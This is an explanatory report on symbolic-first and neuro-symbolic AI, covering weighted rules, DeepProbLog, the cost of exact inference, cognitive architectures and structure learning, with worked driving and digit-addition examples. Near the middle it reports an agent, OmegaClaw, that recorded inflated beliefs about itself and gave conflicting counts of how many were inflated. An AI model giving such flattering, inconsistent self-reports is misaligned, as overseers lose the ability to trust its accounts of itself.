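# Symbolic-first AI with learned components: how it works, why it lost favour, and whether it is easier to interpret

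## What a symbolic-first system is

A symbolic-first AI system reaches its answers by running explicit rules, graphs or programs, and uses machine learning to supply some of what they need. Such systems are part of neuro-symbolic AI, a wider field that combines neural networks with logic and other symbolic methods. In most current AI, including large language models, by contrast, a neural network trained end to end on data computes the output from the input. Symbolic methods dominated much of early AI research and later lost ground to neural networks. Advocates still argue, among other things, that systems built on symbolic methods are easier for people to follow and check. Whether that is true depends on the evidence, on which systems count as symbolic, and on what "interpretable" means.

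### Symbols, rules and subsymbolic numbers

The classic account of a symbol comes from Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). It describes symbols as physical patterns that can form parts of larger patterns, called expressions. A symbol system is a machine with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. On this account, a symbol's name doesn't affect what it designates. A programmer could replace `pedestrian` with `x17` throughout a driving program and the car would behave the same. The symbol's grounding, its connection to people on the road, is whatever makes the program's behaviour depend on them.

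Newell and Simon also proposed that a symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. People can build a symbolic-first system without accepting a claim nearly this strong.

A rule uses symbols to state a condition and the conclusion that follows if it holds. A knowledge base stores rules and facts, and an inference engine is a general program that applies the rules to derive new facts. It can work forward from the known facts, or backward from a question to the facts that would answer it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes this two-part design in MYCIN, an early program that gave doctors advice in the form of a consultation. Its designers wanted it to give expert-level answers, be understandable to people, and take in new knowledge easily. Keeping the rules separate from the engine makes it easier to add knowledge, since an expert can add a rule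 without changing the engine. Logic is one way to write down such knowledge. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, also list knowledge graphs (networks of named things and the relations between them), decision trees, and Bayesian networks, which are graphs of probabilistic dependence.

A neural network, by contrast, consists of many simple units. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the activations of the units connected to it and the strengths of those connections. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) calls these activations "subsymbols" and the approach that models thinking with them "subsymbolic". A network typically uses many activations to represent what a symbolic program represents with one symbol, and many small numerical operations to do what the program does in one discrete step, such as fetching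 an item from memory. The activations of a network that recognises pedestrians, if printed out, would be a long list of decimals, most of them meaningless to a reader on their own.

### A car that stops

A simplified driving system from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) is a good running example. Its only rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise proceed. The rule cannot be applied directly to a camera image, so a neural network first estimates the probability of each condition from the image. It might give `red_light` a probability of 0.9 and `pedestrian` 0.2. A symbol that gets its probability from a network is called a neural predicate.

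The rule then turns those two numbers into a decision. If the two probabilities are independent, there are four cases to consider:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Rule's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | proceed |

The cases that call for a stop add up to 0.92, so the car stops. In general, for an image x, a set of rules K and an action y, the system computes

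p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c; K) · p(c | x),

where the sum runs over every combination c of symbol values. The network supplies p(c | x) and the rules supply p(y | c; K).

The example is a smaller version of a task from the driving dataset BDD-OIA. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes the full task as having about 16,000 training frames, four possible actions and 21 yes/no concepts. The rules are still short. A left turn, for instance, requires some sign that the turn is possible, such as a left lane, and no sign against it, such as an obstacle or a solid line. But 21 yes/no concepts have about two million combinations, which is one reason practical systems try to avoid computing the sum term by term.

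### Which part computes the output

Neuro-symbolic AI has no agreed definition. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, complain of an "alphabet soup" of systems and offer a formal definition to cover them. They define a neuro-symbolic model as a combination of a logic function, which selects the states of affairs that satisfy a formula, and a belief function, which assigns each state a weight. Inference multiplies the two functions and adds up the results over all the states, as in the driving table. They fit 26 existing systems into this scheme. Srinivasan, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design*, classify hybrid systems by whether the neural and symbolic parts each mainly learn or mainly reason. They concede that real components usually do some learning and some reasoning.

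This report uses a narrower definition because neither scheme classifies systems by what produces the answer when they run, which matters most for interpretability. A system is symbolic-first if explicit rules, graphs or programs compute its output at run time and the learned components only serve that computation. A fairly practical test is to write down everything the learned components supplied for a given case, switch them off, and see whether the remaining rules still lead to the output. In the car example they do, because anyone with the numbers 0.9 and 0.2 and the rule can calculate 0.92 by hand.

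The word "explicit" matters in this definition because neural networks can contain symbolic structure that nobody put there. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that symbolic structures approximate the internal representations of a variety of networks closely enough to write each representation as an equation. The tasks were ones that a simple symbolic program could do perfectly, unlike most language tasks. Still, the result means that a system can be both neural and symbolic. Such a system would not be symbolic-first, because the rules would be part of an analyst's description and the machine would still be running the network.

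The best-known classification of the field is computer scientist Henry Kautz's list of six types. The table below follows the summary by Scaraggi and colleagues and adds a verdict on each type.

| Kautz's type | How the parts fit together | Example | Symbolic-first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conventional neural network; any symbols are only its input and output | A standard language model | No |
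| 2 | A symbolic problem solver calls a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo, which plays Go | Yes |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic reasoner each do their own part of the task | NS-VQA, which answers questions about images | Yes, if the reasoner produces the answer |
| 4 | Symbolic rules shape the training of a network | | No |
| 5 | Rules enter the network's training objective and connection strengths | Logic Tensor Networks | Usually not |
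| 6 | A network with symbolic reasoning fully integrated inside it | None yet, according to Kautz | No |

The driving system belongs to Kautz's Type 3. Kautz orders the types from loose to tight integration, and Scaraggi and colleagues describe this order as a scale of maturity. Symbolic-first designs rank near the bottom of that scale because, by definition, their symbolic and learned parts stay separate.

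A system's type does not always determine whether it passes the test, though. Logic Tensor Networks translate rules into functions that accept degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so that a network can learn from them. This makes them the standard example of Type 5. But the version that Marconato and colleagues describe also uses the rules at run time, so it passes the test. It takes the most probable combination of symbols and then picks the label that best satisfies the rules.

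### Hard cases

A game player like AlphaGo passes the test. The network estimates how good positions are and the search procedure uses those estimates to pick a move, so the explicit program computes the output. However, the test does not measure how much of the skill lies in the program.

A language model that calls a calculator is not a symbolic-first system. The calculator's result goes back into the model as text, which the model may use, misread or ignore. Without the model, the system has no way to get from that result to a reply. This arrangement is now very common, and many researchers would call it neuro-symbolic. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that symbolic tools are already central to the current generation of frontier models. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) mention, but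 do not settle, a debate over whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. Here, the choice of tool matters less than whether the model or the symbolic program determines the final answer. Belle and Marcus also describe Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a question into logical formulas and a symbolic program then computes the solution. Logic-LM is symbolic-first, even though the translation may be wrong.

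The reverse arrangement, a fixed program that calls a language model at each step, may or may not be symbolic-first. Suppose a program for checking expense claims asks a model whether the receipt shows a date, whether the date falls within the trip, and whether the amounts match, and then approves the claim if all three answers are yes. The program computes the decision and the model only supplies the inputs, much as the network does for the car. Now suppose the program asks a model to outline a report, then draft it, then polish it. The order of the steps is explicit, but the output is whatever the last call returned. That hardly counts as symbolic-first, and the definition has to exclude programs that merely pass text along. Many real systems will fall between these two, and for them the label is a matter of degree.

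Networks trained with rules in their loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) fail the test, although they can look very much like systems that pass. The standard method, semantic loss, penalises a network during training for assigning probability to outputs that break the rules. The rules play no part after training. Marconato and colleagues note that semantic loss and an explicit rule layer have the same effect on the underlying network if training succeeds completely. But an explicit layer of the kind in the driving example gives a forbidden output a probability of exactly zero even when training falls short. A network trained with semantic loss guarantees this only if it reached zero loss in training, and even then the guarantee may not carry over to new data.

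A decision tree learned from data easily qualifies as symbolic-first, and it may contain no neural network. It computes its answer through a series of explicit tests, whether those tests were learned or written by hand. The example mainly shows that a symbolic-first system can still be hard to interpret. A doctor could learn something from a tree that tests age and blood pressure, but not from one that tests the brightness of pixel 4,017.

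### What learning can supply

Learning can enter a symbolic-first system in four places, and a given system may use several of them.

Learning can set the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each rule or link counts towards the answer. A driving system might have a rule that a wet road is a reason to slow down, and learn from recorded drives how strong a reason it is.

It can also find the structure, meaning which rules or links the system contains. A learner might work out from the same recordings that red lights belong in the stopping rule and green cars do not. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, stresses how much harder this is. Any curve-fitting technique can set weights, but finding structure means searching through combinations of rules, which the survey classes as NP-complete (no known method solves all large cases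 quickly). However, a system that only learns weights depends heavily on the rules people give it, so poor rules make a poor model. An earlier survey, *From Statistical Relational to Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2020), points out that many neuro-symbolic systems turn the search for structure into a search for weights by listing candidate rules from a template and then learning a number for each.

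The readings of raw input are the part that the camera network supplies in the driving example.

Finally, learning can set the order of search. The stopping rule needs no search, but a planner that has to choose a sequence of twenty manoeuvres does, and a network can suggest which manoeuvres to try first.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

People who call these systems interpretable may mean that a person can follow the steps, that the symbols' meanings are known, or that someone can predict or monitor what the system will do. A system can have some of these properties without the others.

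Symbolic-first systems have the best claim to readable steps. The car's trace, or record of a decision, would show the two probabilities, the rule and the result. Marra and colleagues describe such explanations as faithful to the symbolic computation, but add that they do not explain how the network produced its symbols. For example, the trace would show the 0.9 but not what in the image led to it.

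Knowing what the symbols mean is harder. Developers usually train systems like the car on the final action alone, because labelling every pedestrian and every light is expensive. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian will still make the car stop at the right moments. Every step of its trace would be readable, but the trace would list a red light as the reason for stopping even when there was no red light. Marconato and colleagues therefore treat these systems as interpretable only if their symbols are properly grounded. Marra and colleagues call a neuro-symbolic model interpretable by design only if the symbolic reasoning stays within bounded complexity and the neural and symbolic parts agree on what the symbols mean.

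Prediction means saying in advance how the system will act in a new situation, and monitoring means catching a bad output before it takes effect. Readable steps and well-grounded symbols ought to help with both, which is roughly the argument for easier monitoring. But they may not be enough, since ten thousand clear rules can interact in ways that nobody foresees. They may also be unnecessary. Marra and colleagues discuss shields, which are separate symbolic layers that check an agent's proposed actions against a formal specification and can block them. A shield can be added to an ordinary neural network that nobody can read, though its guarantees still depend on assumptions about perception. For example, a shield that forbids driving on when `pedestrian` is true is of little use if the network has classified the pedestrian as `red_light`.

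## How learning sets the weights on rules and facts

The driving system's rule has no exceptions, but drivers sometimes pass a red light, for example when a police officer waves them through. In pure logic, a recorded drive that breaks a rule counts as impossible, and two rules that contradict each other make every statement provable. Weighting the rules solves both problems, and a learning method can estimate the weights from data.

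### Weighted rules

The classic version of this idea is Markov logic, which Richardson and Domingos introduced in *Markov logic networks* (2006). It attaches a weight to every rule in a knowledge base and uses the weights to give a probability to each possible world. A possible world is a complete assignment of true or false to every statement, such as "there is a red light, and the car does not stop". The probability of a world x is

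P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ w_i n_i(x)),

where w_i is the weight of rule i, n_i(x) is the number of cases in x where rule i holds, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1. With positive weights, a world that breaks a rule is less likely than one that doesn't, but it is still possible.

With a single video frame and the single rule "a red light implies stopping", with weight w, there are four possible worlds. Only the world with a red light and no stop breaks the rule. Before the division by Z, that world gets exp(0) = 1 and the other three get e^w each. Given a red light, only two worlds remain, so the probability of stopping is e^w/(1 + e^w). If the recorded drives contained 100 frames with a red light and the car stopped in 90 of them, the odds of stopping would be 9 to 1. The weight that fits is the logarithm of those odds, ln 9 or about 2.2, because 9/(1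 + 9) = 0.9. A weight of zero would mean a 50% chance of stopping, and as the weight grows towards infinity, the rule approaches the strict version.

*CLARK* (Khan, Gherardini and colleagues, 2026) applies the same conversion to two medical datasets. The program starts with a graph of findings, each with a score p between 0 and 1, and gives each finding a starting weight of log(p/(1 − p)). It then adds candidate rules, learns their weights and drops the unstable ones.

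There are usually too many rules to solve for the weights by hand, so the learning method starts with a guess and improves it in small steps. To decide whether to raise or lower a rule's weight, it takes the number of times the rule holds in the data and subtracts the number of times the current weights predict it should hold. With a starting weight of 0, the model predicts 50 stops in the 100 red-light frames. The data contain 90, so the difference is +40 and the weight goes up. At a weight of 3, the model predicts about 95 stops, so the difference is −5 and the weight comes down. At 2.2 the two counts agree and learning stops. Richardson and Domingos note that the log-likelihood of the data, which the method maximises, is concave in the weights, so the method can't get stuck at a peak lower than the highest one.

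The expected count is hard to compute because it depends on the probabilities of all possible worlds. Richardson and Domingos tested Markov logic on a database about a university computer science department. Four volunteers wrote 96 rules for it, such as "if a student is an author of a paper, so is her advisor". The rules contradicted one another, so they would not have worked unchanged in ordinary logic. Even after the researchers split the database by research area, each part had on average about 58,000 statements that could be true or false. They tried to estimate the expected counts by random sampling, but the sampling did not converge in a reasonable time. They instead used pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts whether each statement is true from the recorded truth values of the statements directly connected to it. Calculating pseudo-likelihood requires no sum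 over whole worlds, but the weights that maximise it are not necessarily the ones that make the data most likely.

### Rules that read from a neural network

Markov logic as described so far takes its facts from a database, but in the car example they come from a neural network that itself needs training. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) shows how to train such a network through the rules. DeepProbLog adds neural predicates to ProbLog, an older language in which a programmer writes facts with fixed probabilities, such as a 0.1 chance of a burglary.

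Their standard test is adding handwritten digits. The program contains a neural predicate that identifies the digit in an image and a rule that adds the two digits. The training data are pairs of images labelled only with the sum of the two digits, not with the digits themselves.

Suppose the network reads image A as a 3 with probability 0.9 or an 8 with probability 0.1, and image B as a 5 with probability 0.7 or a 0 with probability 0.3. Two combinations add up to 8. The first, 3 and 5, has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the second, 8 and 0, has probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The system adds these to give the sum 8 a probability of 0.66.

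If the label is 8, training should push the probability of that sum from 0.66 towards 1. The rule determines how much each reading matters. Raising the probability that A is a 3 by a small amount raises the probability of the sum by 0.7 times that amount, because a 3 helps only if B is a 5. The factor for B being a 5 is 0.9. Backpropagation, the method that trains ordinary neural networks, then uses these factors to adjust the digit reader's parameters.

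The same calculation can be seen as comparing probabilities before and after the sum is known. The combination of 3 and 5 contributes 0.63 of the 0.66, so given that the sum is 8, the probability that A is a 3 and B is a 5 is 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. The network had given these readings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. With the usual kind of output layer, the correction to each reading is the difference between its old and new probabilities, about 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B, so the less certain reading changes more. The Markov logic update also subtracts an expected value from an observed one, but here nobody observed the individual digits, so a probability inferred from the rule and the label replaces the observed value.

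With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.2% of sums right, against 93.5% for a plain network trained to go straight from two images to a sum. The gap widened with less data, to 92.2% against 78.3% with 3,000 pairs and 67.2% against 23.6% with 300, although DeepProbLog's results varied a lot between runs with so few pairs. Manhaeve and colleagues explain that the plain network has to learn 100 digit combinations, while DeepProbLog's digit reader has to learn only ten digits. The comparison is a little uneven because the DeepProbLog program already contains addition and the plain network doesn't, though supplying such knowledge is largely the point of writing down rules. The digit reader also scored 93.4% on sums of two-digit numbers with no further training.

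DeepProbLog can also learn ordinary probabilities in the program alongside the network. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a fraction of the labels with random numbers and added a rule that each label is random with some unknown probability. When the true fraction of random labels was 0.8, the program learned 0.803 and still got 73% of clean test sums right, against 9% for the plain network. A learned number can hardly be easier to interpret, but this depends on the symbols keeping their intended meanings. In 4 of 10 runs on a simplified poker game, the network that reads the cards had confused some of them, for instance by swapping queens and aces.

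### The cost of exact probabilities

Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that satisfy a formula is called weighted model counting. Two images of digits have 100 possible combinations, while two four-digit numbers take eight images and have 100 million. Some problems have shortcuts, but in general weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all such problems.

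*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) proves that computing the exact slopes that training needs is as hard as computing the probabilities, because each slope is a difference between two weighted counts. For the car, the slope for `red_light` is the probability of stopping if there is a red light minus the probability of stopping if there isn't, or 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The paper also shows that approximating the slopes with a guaranteed error is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known for that either.

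DeepProbLog avoids listing the worlds one by one by compiling the rules into an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications that reuses results across combinations. In one example that Manhaeve and colleagues use, Mary phones if the alarm sounds and she hears it, and either a burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm. With probabilities of 0.5 for hearing it, 0.1 for a burglary and 0.2 for an earthquake, the circuit computes the probability that Mary phones as 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.14. If every node carries a slope as well as a probability, the same pass also produces the numbers needed for training.

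Compiling is the slow part. In the poker experiment, it took about 1.3 seconds per example, while evaluating the network and the circuit took 0.05 seconds. But the system can reuse a circuit when the network's outputs change, because only the numbers fed into it change. Single-digit addition needs only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum. This works as long as the circuit is small enough to build, and Marra and colleagues warn that its size can grow exponentially with the formula.

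Many of these systems end up computing with circuits, so *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common layer beneath them. DeepLog combines an intermediate language, which specifies what to calculate and in which kind of arithmetic, with software that turns the specification into circuits for graphics processors. Replacing true-or-false logic with degrees of truth changes only one part of the specification. DeepLog can also put a rule either in the running system or in the loss function, so researchers can compare the two designs with everything else held equal.

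Instead of compiling, a system can search and stop early. In *DPNL* (2026), Valentin, Genevès and colleagues describe a method that fixes one symbol at a time and checks whether the answer is already settled. For the car, fixing `red_light` as true is enough, because the car then stops whether or not there is a pedestrian. This one step covers 0.9 of the probability and leaves 0.1 unresolved, so the probability of stopping is between 0.9 and 1. If the system only has to determine whether stopping is more likely than not, the search could end there. On addition problems with randomly generated digit probabilities, the full search handled numbers of seven or more digits, where ProbLog ran out of time. The search is shorter when the answer is settled early, but in bad cases it can still be very long.

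Random sampling takes even less computation, but it is least reliable at the start of training. An untrained digit reader spreads its probability across all the digits, so a random guess at eight digits almost never gives the right sum. When Maene and colleagues trained on four-digit addition, the sampled slopes were of little use until about 700 training steps, when the network's probabilities were concentrated enough for samples to give correct sums. They find that training on larger problems may never reach that stage. Popular approximations without guarantees also did poorly on problems that exact methods could still solve easily.

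According to Marra and colleagues, it is a misconception that this kind of learning needs a symbolic part with smooth slopes, a requirement that would exclude most ordinary programs and solvers. The probability of an answer is a sum of products of the network's outputs, and the rules only decide which products go into the sum. So the probability has a slope with respect to those outputs even if the symbolic program is a black box.

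*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) takes this further, using the second view of the digit calculation. The method can use any inference program to compute the probabilities of the digits given the sum, and it trains the network directly on those probabilities as labels. In the example, the inference program could draw 1,000 random pairs of digits from the network's readings and keep the roughly 660 pairs that add up to 8. About 630 of those would be a 3 and a 5, so both digits would get a label of about 0.95. The method doesn't need the slope of an addition rule. Seibt and colleagues prove that with exact inference the network receives the same update as in the standard method. With approximate inference, the update differs and is only as good as the approximation.

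### Numbers in cognitive architectures

The numbers described so far express how likely something is. Cognitive architectures, which are programs meant to model or reproduce a whole mind, also use numbers to decide what the system remembers and does next. The best-known example is ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed to model human memory and skill. It stores facts as small symbolic records and skills as if-then rules, and it uses learned numbers to choose which fact to recall and which rule to apply.

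Each fact has an activation, which rises when the system uses the fact and decays afterwards. Its basic level is

B = ln(Σ t_j^−d),

where t_j is the time since the j-th use and d is a decay rate, usually 0.5. A fact that the system used 4 and 25 seconds ago has a level of ln(0.5 + 0.2), or about −0.36. After another 100 seconds without use it drops to about −1.67. Facts related to the current situation get an extra boost, and some random noise is added. The system can recall the fact if the total exceeds a threshold, and the higher the total, the faster the recall. The rules have a separate number, called utility. When a rule leads to a reward R, its utility U moves to U + α(R − U), where α is a learning rate. If the utility is 4, the reward 10 and the rate 0.2, the new utility is 5.2. Here too the update is the observed value minus the expected one. When several rules apply, the one with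 the highest utility, after some noise, usually wins.

These numbers are easy to follow, but they don't measure truth. A false belief the system uses every day will have a higher activation than a true one it hasn't used for a month.

OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at general intelligence, stores a statement's truth separately from its importance. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, trace it to an earlier system whose code became public in 2008. Its memory, the Atomspace, is a graph in which links can join more than two nodes and can also point to other links. In the original OpenCog, a statement's truth value consists of a strength and a confidence, and a separate attention value records how important the statement is now and in the long run. The attention value guides which statements get processing time and which ones the system forgets. The two-part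 truth value helps a reader see how much evidence supports a statement. Stopping at 90 of 100 red lights and at 9 of 10 both give a strength of 0.9, but the first has a higher confidence. In Markov logic, the best-fitting weight is ln 9 in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from the weight how much evidence is behind it.

OpenCog's project page now lists the components that did this reasoning and managed attention among its "fossils", experiments that the developers learned from but found unworkable. Hyperon, a largely new design by the organisation SingularityNET, keeps the Atomspace and adds MeTTa, a programming language whose programs are part of the graph.

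In 2026 the Hyperon team joined this memory to a language model in an agent called OmegaClaw. According to a developer guide, *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, the control loop is about 200 lines of MeTTa, and the language model calls two engines for reasoning under uncertainty. One of them, Probabilistic Logic Networks, shares its name with a component on OpenCog's list of fossils. OmegaClaw is not symbolic-first by the test in the previous section, because the language model decides when to call the engines and writes the replies.

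Most of the evidence about how well it works is anecdotal. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Hyperon's co-founder Ben Goertzel describes the symbolic layer as thin but real, and recounts how the agent recorded seven beliefs about itself as honestly as it could. The explicit memory made these beliefs easy to inspect but did not ensure they were accurate. Several were inflated, which only a colleague's challenge revealed. The agent wrote in one message that five of the seven were inflated, and in a later one that the colleague had caught two of the seven. Goertzel repeats both figures without comment.

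### What a reader can infer from a weight

Richardson and Domingos describe a Markov logic weight as the log odds between a world where the rule holds and one where it doesn't, other things being equal. With only one rule, this is easy to interpret, and a weight of 2.2 means odds of 9 to 1. But rules usually share symbols, so changing whether one rule holds often changes whether another does. Other things then don't stay equal, and the weight no longer corresponds to one probability.

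Duplicate rules can make individual weights misleading. Suppose one expert writes "a red light implies stopping" and another "a lit top lamp implies stopping", and the two conditions occur together in every recorded frame. The data determine only the sum of the two weights, 2.2. Weights of 2.2 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do 5.2 and −3, even though the −3 looks like evidence against stopping. Richardson and Domingos add a penalty that favours small weights, which would split the total into 1.1 and 1.1. A reader who looked at either rule alone would then conclude that drivers stop at 75% of red lights, when the true figure is 90%. The different solutions would also make different predictions in a city where the red lamp is at the bottom.

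The overlap can be harder to spot. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, consider two people, Anna and Kilian, who each answer the door if the other doesn't. They write this as two rules and give each a weight of ln 2. Alone, each rule would give odds of 2 to 1 that one person answers when the other stays seated. But both rules are logically equivalent to "at least one of them answers", so their weights add and the odds become 4 to 1. The model also gives a probability of 4/13 to both of them going to the door, which the rules were meant to prevent. Rückschloß and Weitkämper conclude that finite weights of this kind "lack an intuitive interpretation".

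Even a single rule can surprise a reader, because its weight counts once for every case it covers. Take the rule "if a car ahead brakes, stop", again with weight 2.2. If one car ahead brakes, the probability of stopping is 90%. If three do, the odds of stopping are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, or about 99.9%. A rule can also change the probability of a symbol it doesn't seem to constrain. With only the red-light rule in the model, a weight of 2.2 lowers the probability of a red light from 50% to 36%, because frames without a red light can never break the rule. Richardson and Domingos recommend giving each symbol its own weight to offset such effects, but this works only roughly.

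So to find out what a rule contributes, it is safer to remove it, run the model again and see which answers change than to rely on its weight. The second run takes more computation, and this test may miss the contribution of a rule that has a duplicate.

ProbLog's probabilities are easier to read. A probability of 0.8 on "a red light causes a stop" is the chance that a red light is enough by itself to stop the car, whatever other rules the program contains. If a pedestrian is enough with probability 0.5, a red light and a pedestrian together stop the car with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The learned value still depends on the other rules. If the program had no rule about pedestrians, training would attribute some of the stops they caused to red lights, and the learned value would be above 0.8.

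## How learning chooses the rules and the structure

A method that only sets weights needs someone to supply the rules first. When nobody knows the right rules or has time to write them, a learning method has to choose the rules too.

### Why structure is harder to learn than weights

A learning method can improve a weight in small steps, but a link is either in the system or not, so there is no gradient to follow when choosing links. Whether one link helps can also depend on which others are present, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of possible links.

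Bayesian networks show how quickly. In such a network, arrows run to each variable from the variables it directly depends on (its parents), and a set of parameters gives the variable's probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. The arrows may not form a loop, which makes the network a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Two variables allow three DAGs: one with no arrow, and one for each direction the arrow could point. Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning*, list the totals for up to eight variables:

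| Variables | Possible DAGs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 6 | about 3.8 million |
| 7 | about 1.1 billion |
| 8 | about 790 billion |

The totals come from a formula that Robinson published in 1973:

G(n) = Σ (−1)^(i−1) · C(n, i) · 2^(i(n−i)) · G(n−i),

where i runs from 1 to n, C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i variables out of n, and G(0) = 1. Every DAG has at least one variable with no incoming arrow. The formula picks i such variables, lets each of them point or not point at each of the others, and lets the others form a smaller DAG. The alternating signs correct for counting some graphs more than once. For three variables this gives 36 − 12 + 1 = 25.

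About 10^80 DAGs could connect the 21 concepts in the full driving task, roughly the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, according to *Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (2018). Kitson and colleagues report that finding the best-scoring graph remains NP-hard even if each variable has at most three parents and the time to score a graph doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

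More data doesn't always show which structure is correct. Suppose a red light makes the car ahead brake, and its braking makes our car stop. The chain "light, car ahead, our car" and the same chain with both arrows reversed fit the recordings equally well. In both, once we know whether the car ahead braked, the light carries no further information about our car. But their predictions differ if an engineer forces our car to stop, because the reversed chain predicts that the car ahead will brake and the light will turn red. In the thesis *Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu (2024) warns that choosing arbitrarily among equivalent models could lead to unsafe decisions.

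### Learning rules and programs from examples

Inductive logic programming, which Muggleton founded as a field in 1991, learns logical rules directly. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, describe a task as three sets: background facts, positive examples and negative examples. The learner looks for rules that, together with the facts, imply as many positive and as few negative examples as possible.

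In their opening example, Alice is happy and Bob, Claire and Dave are not. Alice and Bob build Lego for a living, and Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. The rule "Lego builders are happy" fails because of Bob, and "people who enjoy Lego are happy" fails because of Claire. The learner therefore needs both conditions:

`happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". Rules can also refer to themselves. For example, from three words and their last letters, a learner can find a rule that works for words of any length. If a word has only one letter, that letter is the last. Otherwise, the word's last letter is the last letter of the part after its first letter.

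There are infinitely many possible rules, so people limit the search, for example by capping the number of variables in a rule. Cropper and Dumančić call choosing these limits a major challenge. Some learners start with a rule that is too general and add conditions, and others start with one that is too specific and remove them. The approach needs few examples and produces rules that specialists can read, which made it popular in drug design. It also generated hypotheses for the Robot Scientist, a machine that ran its own experiments on yeast genes. But the learner can only combine the relations someone has given it, so it can't find the rule above if the background facts don't include who enjoys Lego.

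*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that adds to its own vocabulary. It writes programs for a set of tasks, finds fragments that recur in its solutions, and turns them into functions that later programs can use. A neural network, trained partly on tasks made up from random programs, suggests which functions to try. While learning to process lists, the system built a function for the nth largest number and used it to find, in under ten minutes, a program that sorts a list with five function calls. Written in the starting vocabulary, the same program takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

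In *HOUDINI* (Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2018), a symbolic search proposes how to connect a set of neural networks, and gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, then sets their parameters. The search rejects any program that would feed one part the wrong type of data. On a shortest-path task using a grid of speed-limit signs, HOUDINI arrived at the outline of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a textbook method for such problems, but one step was a neural network that only approximated the textbook calculation. A reader could recognise the algorithm from the outline but could not tell from it how that step worked.

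### Drawing graphs in proportion to their probability

One way to handle equivalent graphs is to keep many of them. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) introduces JSP-GFN, which trains a neural network to draw whole Bayesian networks at random. The aim is to draw each one in proportion to its posterior probability, which is how plausible it is given the data and any prior assumptions.

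1. The process starts with all the variables and no arrows.
2. The neural network reads the current graph and gives a probability of stopping.
3. If the process continues, the network gives a probability to every arrow that is not already there and would not form a loop. The process adds one of them at random and returns to step 2.
4. Once it stops, the network draws the parameters for every variable, based on the finished graph.

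Each result, a graph G with parameters θ, has a score, or reward, for the data D:

R(G, θ) = P(D | θ, G) · P(θ | G) · P(G).

The first factor measures how well the result fits the data, and the other two express what seemed plausible beforehand. The reward is proportional to the posterior probability, but converting one into the other would require adding up the rewards of every possible graph. JSP-GFN avoids this by comparing graphs that differ by one arrow. Leaving the parameters aside, the condition for a graph G and a graph G′ with one more arrow is

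R(G′) · P(back to G | G′) · P(stop | G) = R(G) · P(add the arrow | G) · P(stop | G′).

The "back" probability is a fixed number, such as an equal chance for each arrow in G′ to have been the last one added.

With two variables, suppose the empty graph has a reward of 2 and the two graphs with an arrow have rewards of 4 each. The rewards total 10, so the network should draw the three graphs with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. It does so if it stops at the empty graph with probability 0.2 and otherwise adds either arrow with equal chance. After adding an arrow, it has to stop, because a second arrow would form a loop. The condition holds, since 4 × 1 × 0.2 and 2 × 0.4 × 1 are both 0.8. Training adjusts the network to shrink any difference between the two sides. In the full method, the probability of drawing particular parameters replaces the probability of stopping. Deleu and colleagues prove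 that if the condition holds everywhere, the network draws every result in proportion to its reward.

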